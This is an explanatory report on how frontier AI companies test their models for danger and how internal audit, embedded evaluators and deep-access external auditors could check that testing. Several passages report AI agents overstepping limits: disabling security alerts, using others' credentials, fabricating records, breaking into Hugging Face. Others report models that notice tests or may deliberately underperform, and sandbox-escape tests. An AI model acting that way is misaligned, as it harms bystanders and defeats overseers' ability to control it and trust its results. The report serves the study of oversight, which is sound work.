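# Resources and outside audit of AI companies' safety testing teams

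## What safety testing teams do and what an audit of them checks

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their own models for danger before letting other people use them. At a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic), an internal safety testing team looks for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. The company uses the team's findings to help decide whether to train a model further, give it to its own staff or release it. The testers might find a reason to hold a model back, but they work for the company that hopes to sell it, and few people outside the company can see how well they did the work.

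A safety testing team's basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Usually the testers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. One evaluation might measure a model's knowledge of how to handle viruses. Another might give it an office task that it cannot finish and record whether it reports the failure. The team also does red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model or its safeguards fail.

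### From training to release

The team first has to choose which dangers to test for. Much of that choice is set out in the company's safety framework, its published rules on what it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. (OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company still has the Preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team*.) Some of the dangers are skills that a criminal could use, such as hacking or biology, and others are things a model does without being asked. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6.2 models included checking whether agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) bypass explicit denials of permission,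 hide obstacles from the user, expose sensitive data or obey unauthorised requests from other agents, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

A safety testing team never quite finishes building its tests. When it finds a new way for a model to go wrong, it often writes a fixed set of tasks that test for it and runs them on later models to check whether the failure has returned. These tasks become less reliable over time, because newer models may detect signs of a test that earlier models missed, such as invented data or an odd response from a tool, and change their behaviour.

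Then the team runs the tests, starting well before the model is finished. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour at each step and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. Once the company's own researchers start to use a model, monitors watch it on real work, where it can fail in ways nobody wrote a test for. One agent that was told not to send Slack messages took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI also gives AI "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to try to provoke bad behaviour. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

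Early testing matters because a model can do damage before customers use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. (Apollo is an outside group that tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sorts the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at release.

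As release approaches, the team tests the model, the developers fix the problems it finds, and the team tests again. It reports the results in a system card, the document in which a company describes its tests of a model, and advises the people who decide whether to release it. OpenAI bases those decisions on evaluation scores, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial tests. Managers therefore receive a judgement based on mixed evidence with no simple pass mark, which makes it hard for anyone else to check afterwards.

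### What the work needs

The work draws on six resources, and a shortage of each leaves its own mark.

- Skilled people. To judge how far GPT-5 could help a novice with dangerous biology, OpenAI had a panel of specialists try their own scenarios from start to finish on a version of the model that refuses nothing, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A team without such people leaves whole dangers untested, or goes on running tests that models have outgrown.
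- Calendar time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release, reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days, NPR reports. A standard that several evaluation groups have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio is an outsider, but haste would look much the same inside the company: dropped tests, few repeat runs, findings that arrive after the decision.
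- Computing power. Testers need it to give a model many attempts and long ones, to train it further for the test, and to watch it at work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. When testers run short, the model looks weaker than it is.
- Access to the final model, and to a version without safeguards. If the company keeps training after the testers have finished, their results describe a model that nobody will use. If they get only the version that refuses harmful requests, they learn little about the skill underneath.
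- Secure test environments. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that at two outside testing partners model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries of the test. A weak environment can show itself through an accident like that, or through a standstill: after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI paused some work on models that could run code or reach the internet, and its testing slowed, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.
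- Authority to delay. That same August OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Where testers have no such backing, a serious finding appears in the system card and the release date stays where it was.

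Several of these shortages produce test results that look reassuring to outsiders. If a model fails to design a pathogen, the company reports a failure in the system card, whether the model lacks the skill or the testers had only two days and a small budget to find it. Readers can't conclude much from the result without knowing what went into the test.

Outside testers need most of the same things. A draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers expected companies to give them, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that this went far beyond existing norms. It also complained that compliance reports every six months would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork. This second complaint deserves some weight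 whoever makes it, because the people best able to answer an auditor's questions are often those who should be running the tests.

### Four steps to catching a danger

For a testing team to stop a danger, four things have to happen in order:

1. A test covers the danger.
2. The test brings it out.
3. The testers report it.
4. Managers act on the report.

Suppose a model can plan and carry out a break-in to a company's network. If the testing team has no test with a realistic network, nobody learns that the model can do this. If the team has such a test but gives the model only an hour, when a real attacker would spend a week, the model fails and looks safe. Even if the model succeeds, the testers may report only "some improvement over the previous model" in their summary for an executive. An executive who reads a blunt warning may still release the model.

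Testers call the second step elicitation. The EU's Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to match the capabilities of likely misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This can mean giving the model more computing time per answer or better tools and prompts, or fine-tuning it, which is extra training aimed at the task. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as dangerous as its staff could make it, in order to estimate the worst that a malicious user might achieve.

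Elicitation is also harder when models notice that they are being tested, and one study found an effect that OpenAI did not expect. The models that did the most "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what the evaluator wants, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was a fair guide to which models behaved better but a poorer guide to how often any of them would misbehave.

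Resources mainly affect the first two steps. More biologists and more computing power let a team test for more dangers and draw out more of what a model can do. Independence, meaning freedom from the company's wish for a particular answer, mainly affects the last two. This division is a way to sort the arguments, not a finding about where testing goes wrong, and the two halves overlap. For example, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. A narrower scope damages the first step, however large the budget. A rushed team may also write a muddled report even if no one tries to influence what it says.

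A little arithmetic shows why the distinction is still worth having. Let p₁ be the chance that a test covers the danger, p₂ the chance that the test brings it out once it is covered, and so on through the list. The chance of stopping the danger is then p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. With 0.9 at every step it comes to about 0.66. If managers act on only half of the warnings they get, no testing budget can lift the total above 0.5. The reverse holds too: perfectly honest reporting does nothing about a danger that no test covers. (The numbers are invented.)

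### Second tests and audits

People other than the testers can check the work in several ways. One is a third-party evaluation, in which an organisation that does not belong to the developer tests a model and gives a second opinion on it. SecureBio's four days with Astra are an example.

In an internal audit, a unit of the company checks its other units and reports to the board instead of to their managers. It might check the records of a recent release to see whether the testers ran every test the safety framework calls for. Signatories to the EU's Code must assign oversight and assurance roles within the company and ensure adequate resources, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

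In an external audit, independent reviewers check a company's safety claims and practices against evidence and a standard, much as financial auditors check its accounts each year. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers in which auditors have deep access to non-public information, with four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can support. OpenAI has allowed a narrower outside check of its testers' work, limited to one question about one model. When it fine-tuned gpt-oss to test the worst case, few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so it asked outside assessors to review the method and evidence over several weeks. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI says it recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for refusing the others.

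An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for a period, with some of the access its staff have. The evaluator may test models, check the work of the company's own testers, or both. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of Apollo's people would spend four months inside OpenAI. They are to investigate whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can elicit subversion, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

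In a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read selected unpublished tests, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough. Testing the model again would show whether OpenAI's result holds up, but not which dangers OpenAI left out or how hard its testers tried.

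A full audit of a testing team would follow all four steps. To check coverage, auditors can compare the dangers named in the safety framework with the tests that the team ran. To check elicitation, they need transcripts and records of how much computing power the testers had. To check reporting, they have to compare the raw results with the memo to managers and the system card, because public documents rarely show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result, as Brundage and colleagues point out. For the last step, they need minutes, dates and interviews. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help you find your blind spots.

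Current practice covers much less than this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo, Transluce, the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That looks right for the first phase, but Transluce and OpenAI intend a follow-on assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results inform release decisions. This would extend outside checks to the fourth step.

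People disagree about who should check AI companies' safety testers. Some would keep safety testing inside the company, some would bring in independent auditors with deep access, and others would give the task to a public authority. The choice depends on several disputed questions. One is whether tests miss more when testers have less time and money, as may have happened in other industries. Others are whether testers inside a company can deliver bad news, whether an auditor stays honest when the company pays them, and whether outsiders see enough to judge. People also dispute whether there are enough competent auditors, and who would check them.

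## The case for keeping safety testing inside the company

People who want safety testing to stay inside the company start from the advantage that its staff already know the model. They know which problems appeared halfway through training and how the team patched them, which an outsider would need months to learn. They can also rerun a test the next morning if a result looks odd.

Staff inside a company can test a model throughout its development, as OpenAI's description of its own process illustrates. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and its staff test both the model and its safeguards at each stage. During training, they keep models off the live internet in sandboxes (closed computing environments) and have teams of their strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they should not be able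 to reach. They also measure how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. SecureBio had four days with Astra, after most of this work was over. The comparison is a little unfair to outside testers, though, because OpenAI also decides when they may start.

Company staff can fix the problems they find. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI staff rebuilt the company's research systems so that virtual machines separate a model's work from the underlying computer and the cluster has no route to the internet. An outside tester could have recommended these changes but would have had to wait for someone else to make them. OpenAI has also paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own safety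 standards, and it admits that its new requirements slow down releases. Holding back Astra is probably the best evidence for keeping testing inside the company, because it shows that a company's own checks can stop a release. But outsiders can't tell how many other models came just as close to failing and were released anyway.

Secrecy is another reason to keep safety testing inside the company. Testers handle versions of the model without safeguards and leave a record of which attacks worked. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate an audit's risk to information security as low when employees do the work, because they stay behind the company's existing defences, and high when an outside firm does all of it. The August incidents at OpenAI's two outside testing partners also support keeping the work inside, although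 the Hugging Face break-in had already shown that OpenAI's own research systems needed rebuilding.

### "Then don't release it"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the argument from responsibility bluntly. "We don't need any new laws," he told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September 2026 (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). If a company lacks confidence in a product's safety, he said, "then don't release it" (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). He also rejected the choice between speed and safety as false, saying that companies should move as fast as possible and pause if they sense that a product is not ready (ETV Bharat, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"*, 2026).

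In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that appeared on 23 September, Huang said that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. If labs really have no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification and 20 percent into design, whereas most AI labs, by Huang's estimate, put 80 percent into capability. He expects that balance to flip, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia sells the chips this would take. In the same interview, he argued that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one and that evaluation is part of technical progress, 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If he is right about that, moving evaluation out of the company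 would separate it from the development work it belongs to.

The advice "don't release it" helps a manager who already distrusts the product, but not one whose testers had a few days, found nothing and reported that nothing was wrong. Liability also has gaps. A company can pay for damage on the scale of what OpenAI's test did to Hugging Face, a bystander, but it could not pay for a catastrophe.

Klein objected on the grounds of competition, citing a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang answered that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products, though the employees are probably better placed to know. But Huang supported the letter's call for third-party safety auditors, and OpenAI has invited four groups of outside assessors, so neither wants to exclude outsiders entirely. In practice, the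 case for internal testing has become that the company should stay in charge of the testing and bring in outsiders by agreement, without a law requiring it.

### The White House accord

That is roughly the arrangement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main text, in which each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

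1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
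4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams that run them and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they identify.

The companies also promised to meet and agree on standards and best practices. A company that did all of this thoroughly would go well beyond what Gomez and colleagues found in late 2025. Outside checks at that time mostly covered particular model capabilities and security certificates, and the researchers found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

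However, nobody can make the companies comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, does not create a common government-appointed auditor and does not set a testing method. None of the four layers includes a budget, a minimum number of testing days, a deadline or a duty to publish. A company could meet the requirements of the third layer by choosing a friendly firm and giving it a week. The board committee's duty to see that problems are fixed comes closest to a power to stop a release, but the accord has no penalty for a committee that does nothing. Crowell & Moring report that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

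The second layer also does not solve an old auditing problem. If the internal team checks the controls and helps repair them, it will later be checking its own repairs.

### What an internal audit function would add

Professional auditors deal with this problem by separating the jobs. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their global association, describes this in its three lines model. The first line is the staff who make the product and manage its risks day to day. The second is specialists, such as a risk department, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which does not run any of the work it examines.

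In an AI company, the engineers who train a model would be in the first line and the safety testing team mostly in the second. The third line is harder to find. OpenAI told ETV Bharat that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement report to the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI describes this process without mentioning a separate unit that reports to the committee and has no part in the decisions.

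Gomez and colleagues, who belong to the AI Governance Taskforce of the London group Arcadia Impact, describe what such a unit could look like at a frontier developer. They wrote partly for signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires an assurance role but lets each company choose how to fill it. In their proposal, a chief audit executive heads the unit, draws up a plan of audits for the board to approve, and reports the results to management and the board. The auditors work apart from the product and safety teams, and their rewards do not depend on whether a model gets built or released.

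Auditors could work at three levels. At the model level, they would check, among other things, whether the dangerous-capability tests measure what the model can really do. At the system level, they would examine what surrounds the model, such as logs, access controls and incident response. At the governance level, they would look at who decides on a release and what those people know when they decide.

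Model-level audits examine the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid for longer, but they can miss serious problems entirely. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies but left known holes in its software unpatched. Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan therefore starts with the models. It gives 100 days to the company's tests of hacking ability and another 100 to its safety classifiers (the filters that block harmful output), then 80 to its incident response.

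Auditors employed by the company know its systems and can follow a repair over months. An outside firm can start faster and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and may also be trying to sell it consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix of the two, in which the chief audit executive is an employee who sets the plan, owns the method and brings in specialists for particular audits. A company can change the mix as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

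The mixture also lets the company decide who sees which evidence. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds, and withholding each one weakens an audit in a different way.

| Information | Examples | What auditors cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Plan their audits, or judge the board's oversight |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Judge whether a control is well designed |
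| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Find out whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, raw test results | Check the model itself, or test its safeguards properly |

Under tiered access, general auditors would read policies and minutes on ordinary company systems. Only technical specialists would see model weights or red-teaming logs, working in a "clean room", a closed environment with no outside network and no way to export data. The company can also limit how long someone has access and how much they can see, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Auditors who can't see enough have to say so and offer what the profession calls "limited" instead of "reasonable" assurance.

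A mixed team can still rely heavily on what the company tells it. Gomez and colleagues give METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as a working example. METR based that review mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence.

Audit frequency is the hardest part of the design to carry over from other industries. Internal auditors normally review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. AI companies have been releasing major models roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of the testing team could miss two releases out of three. Quarterly audits would help, but the testers would lose time to interviews and document requests. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, extra ones after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability, rapid reviews of six to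 eight weeks for surprises, and continuous automated checks, though those checks would need auditing too.

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards (2024) require a chief audit executive with too few people or too little money to tell the board how the shortage will affect the audits. They also require an independent assessor from outside the organisation to examine the audit unit, or validate its self-assessment, at least once every five years. A safety testing team that gets half the computing power it asked for has no comparable professional rule to invoke, so it tells its manager.

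These protections have limits. A board can read the warning about resources and do nothing, although its members can't later claim that nobody told them. Five years is also a long interval for an AI company. One that puts out a major release every 110 days would make about 16 in that time. A company that took the idea seriously would need a much shorter interval. It would also have to adopt the standards voluntarily, because they are a profession's rules and don't legally bind AI companies.

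### A team that asked for 20 days

Suppose a testing team asks for 20 working days to measure a new model's hacking ability, and the executive in charge of the launch gives it six. The team drops its longest tests, in which the model spends days inside a simulated company network. The model fails the remaining tests.

Without an internal audit function, the team's leader complains to the head of safety, who takes the complaint to the launch executive's boss. The boss has already announced a launch date. The head of safety may still win the argument, but if not, the complaint goes no further than a handful of emails. The system card correctly states that the testers found no dangerous hacking ability, and the board reads the same statement. When the next team asks for 20 days, it will hear that the last team managed with six.

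If the company has an internal audit function, the leader of the safety testing team can also go to the chief audit executive. The auditor has no power over the schedule and shouldn't have, since approving launch dates would compromise the auditor's independence. Even a rapid review takes weeks, so there is no time for an audit. But the auditor can call the head of the board's committee that afternoon and explain that the company is about to release a model with less testing than its safety framework calls for. The committee can ask for a delay, ask for a limited release, or accept the risk and take responsibility for the decision.

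The slower work happens afterwards. Gomez and colleagues propose searching the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee for releases that went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissent. The auditors could also compare the time that teams asked for with the time they got for each release, which would reveal the problem even if nobody had complained. They would write up a finding with a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response, a named owner and a due date, and later check whether the owner had acted. If six days turns out to be normal, the board learns that its launch schedule doesn't allow enough time for the tests it has promised. The audit function might therefore help the next few models much more than this one.

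### Still an employee

The company pays the chief audit executive, who may well also hold shares that rise when a launch goes well. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the usual complaint that in-house auditing is "marking one's own homework". Recruitment makes this worse, because the people best able to audit a dangerous-capability test have often come from the team that runs it and may have to judge methods they helped to design.

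Defenders of internal audit reply that employees don't all answer to the same people. If the board appoints the auditors, sets their pay and is the only body that can dismiss them, an executive in charge of a launch has much less to threaten them with. The company can exclude auditors from bonuses tied to releases, make former testers wait before they audit their old team, and bring in outside specialists for the most sensitive reviews. Listed companies, banks and public bodies already rely on internal auditors they employ, and internal auditing as a discipline dates from the 1930s.

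This reply is fairly convincing about pressure from managers. It is weaker when the board wants the launch as much as the managers do, because direct access to the board then gives the auditor less protection. Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit at frontier developers, saw genuine independence as a challenge in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. The proposal is also untested. Gomez and colleagues borrow their design from other industries and report no trial of it at an AI company. Even if it worked well, the auditors would report to management and the board, so a customer or a government would have to take the company's word for what the auditors found.

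## The case for independent auditors with deep access

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that independent bodies use confidential evidence to verify frontier developers' safety claims. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) to promote such audits, and four of his nearly 50 co-authors work there too. Others work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of the people behind the proposal would probably get work from it.

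Brundage and colleagues don't think more disclosure can solve the problem. A full description of a safeguard helps people who want to get round it, so companies have good reasons to withhold some details, and much of what they do publish takes an expert to interpret. Someone with the right expertise therefore has to read the confidential material under strict rules and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

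Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more or less conceded the point about documents. The company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Public evidence may also become less useful over time. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for their own staff, where outsiders can't test them, and more capable models may deliberately do badly on tests. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, meaning models that escape human direction. Apollo wants that access for itself, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its warning, because it resulted from an internal test that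 no customer could have observed.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and some system cards didn't name their evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to test rigorously.

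### Why auditors should look beyond the released model

An auditor can examine a released model, correctly find nothing wrong, and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company's work as if it stood for the whole. They describe four ways to make it:

- The company has many models at once, including research versions and custom versions for particular customers, and the auditor sees only the best-behaved one.
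- After the audit, the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, and the findings now describe a product that no longer exists.
- Each part looks safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it piece by piece when software chains its answers into a long task.
- The company guards its public product well and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor checked.

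To avoid these errors, they want auditors to study a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of what the hardware ran can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned, and could also show how much computing power the safety testers got. Governance matters partly because it helps an auditor decide how far to trust everything else. For example, a reassuring memo is weaker evidence if its author stood to gain from a quick launch.

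### Four levels of assurance

Few audits would go this deep, so Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level (AAL). A high level means that the auditor can be very confident in its conclusions, even if it concludes that the company's safeguards are seriously inadequate.

| Level | Length of the engagement | Rough cost | When the authors thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
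| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

The authors describe the cost figures as loose and very uncertain.

Suppose a company claims that it tested a new model adequately for biological risk. Brundage and colleagues list evidence and methods that make it fairly clear what an auditor could check, though they don't work through this example.

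At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system. The company provides several versions of the model through an API (an interface for sending requests from software), shows the model's written reasoning and lets the auditor switch off the filters. The auditor runs a private set of biology tests and does a little red-teaming. If standard methods can bring out dangerous skills, the auditor will probably find them. To judge the company's own testers, the auditor has an organisation chart, some interviews and the company's written statements. The chart might show that two biologists work on the team, but the auditor mostly has to trust any statement from the company that they had enough time. The auditor could conclude that the audit's tests found no dangerous biological skill, but not that the company's own testing was adequate.

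An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. The company provides "gray-box" access, a partial view of the model's internals, along with samples of its training and testing logs, records of how it divided its computing power, and internal safety documents. The auditor can rerun some of the biology tests to see whether they happened as described. If the system card reports 200 attempts at each task and the logs contain 20, the company would have to explain the difference. The auditor can also ask the biologists which tests they dropped, look up how much computing power they received, and read the release checklist to see whether someone signed off on biology before the last results arrived. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an outsider could establish that a testing team was short of staff or time. The auditor still works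 from samples and assumes that the company isn't actively lying, so the audit could miss carefully falsified records or a hidden version of the model.

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine anything, including the weights of every model, the training data and staff messages about safety. The auditor would be there when the biologists asked for 20 days of testing and the launch executive refused, and wouldn't have to reconstruct the dispute from old minutes. The auditor could check whether the company had also tested its internal models for biological risk, and look inside them for signs of a concealed skill. If the company later trained the model further on biology, the certificate would lapse until someone checked again. To fool an AAL-3 auditor, a company would probably have to tamper with the monitoring itself or get several parties to collude. Brundage and colleagues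 still wouldn't expect a deeply suspicious outsider to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that outsider. It borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several audit teams work independently of one another and inspect buildings at short notice. They use logs that reveal tampering and take apart sample chips to check for modifications. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. The teams could largely rule out that someone had edited the biology results or that the company was secretly running a version of the model without safeguards, but they might still miss a completely new method of cheating.

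The levels describe how sure an auditor can be of the facts, but they don't define "adequately". Whether two biologists and 20 days are enough depends on the standard used, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for these audits. An AAL-4 team could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the testers had 20 days without knowing whether they needed 60. Until better criteria exist, auditors would have to rely heavily on the safety framework that the company itself wrote.

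Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. For that review, METR read some existing internal documents and interviewed key employees. The upper levels are much further off, partly because it's hard to prove that nothing is missing when, for example, someone can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

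### Who counts as independent

Nonprofits, audit companies, law firms and accountants could do this work if they met certain conditions. Lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit. An audit firm should avoid depending on one client for much of its income, and it must keep consulting separate from auditing. Its fee can't depend on the result. People who move between a developer and an auditor have to wait before working on audits involving their old employer. Contracts should follow standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

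These conditions are easier to meet in a large profession than in a small one. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it brings in 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could pass that mark with a single contract. Many of the best experts also hold shares in AI companies, and former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors, and would have everyone on the team disclose their holdings. They also say that an auditor on a fixed fee can still be hoping for next year's contract, so they want progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors some other way.

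Internal audit alone does not meet the threshold set by Brundage and colleagues. The chief audit executive whom Gomez and colleagues describe might be independent of the engineers, but both work for a company that has to decide when its own product is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues also worry about groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves until failure becomes hard to imagine. An outside auditor who works with several companies can notice when one skips a test the others find useful, and can pass on good practice, while an internal auditor sees only one company. Brundage and colleagues still want companies to keep their internal checks.

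Bringing in outsiders again raises the concern that company secrets could leak. Brundage and colleagues propose using clean rooms and dividing the most sensitive material among different auditors. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that hides an evaluator's tests from the company and the company's model from the evaluator, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Auditors need to keep their tests secret because a company that sees them could train a model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

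### Amodei's pledge

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outsiders much of the access that Brundage and colleagues had asked for. Anthropic would let outside evaluators in permanently, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported for Fortune. The pledge is the first step of a plan that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out for slowing the development of AI. He wants every frontier developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he called on governments to require it of Anthropic's competitors. He gave the evaluators three tasks:

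1. Verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments.
2. Report incidents.
3. Help assess the alignment of finished models and of the processes that train them.

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Brundage and colleagues had earlier cited both banking and nuclear power plants when they suggested embedded auditors as a simple way to monitor a company continuously. Amodei also argued that if companies agree to slow down, each needs a way to know that the others are doing so. Embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, he is quoted as saying in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

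Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea" and that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). OpenAI announced its own agreements in November.

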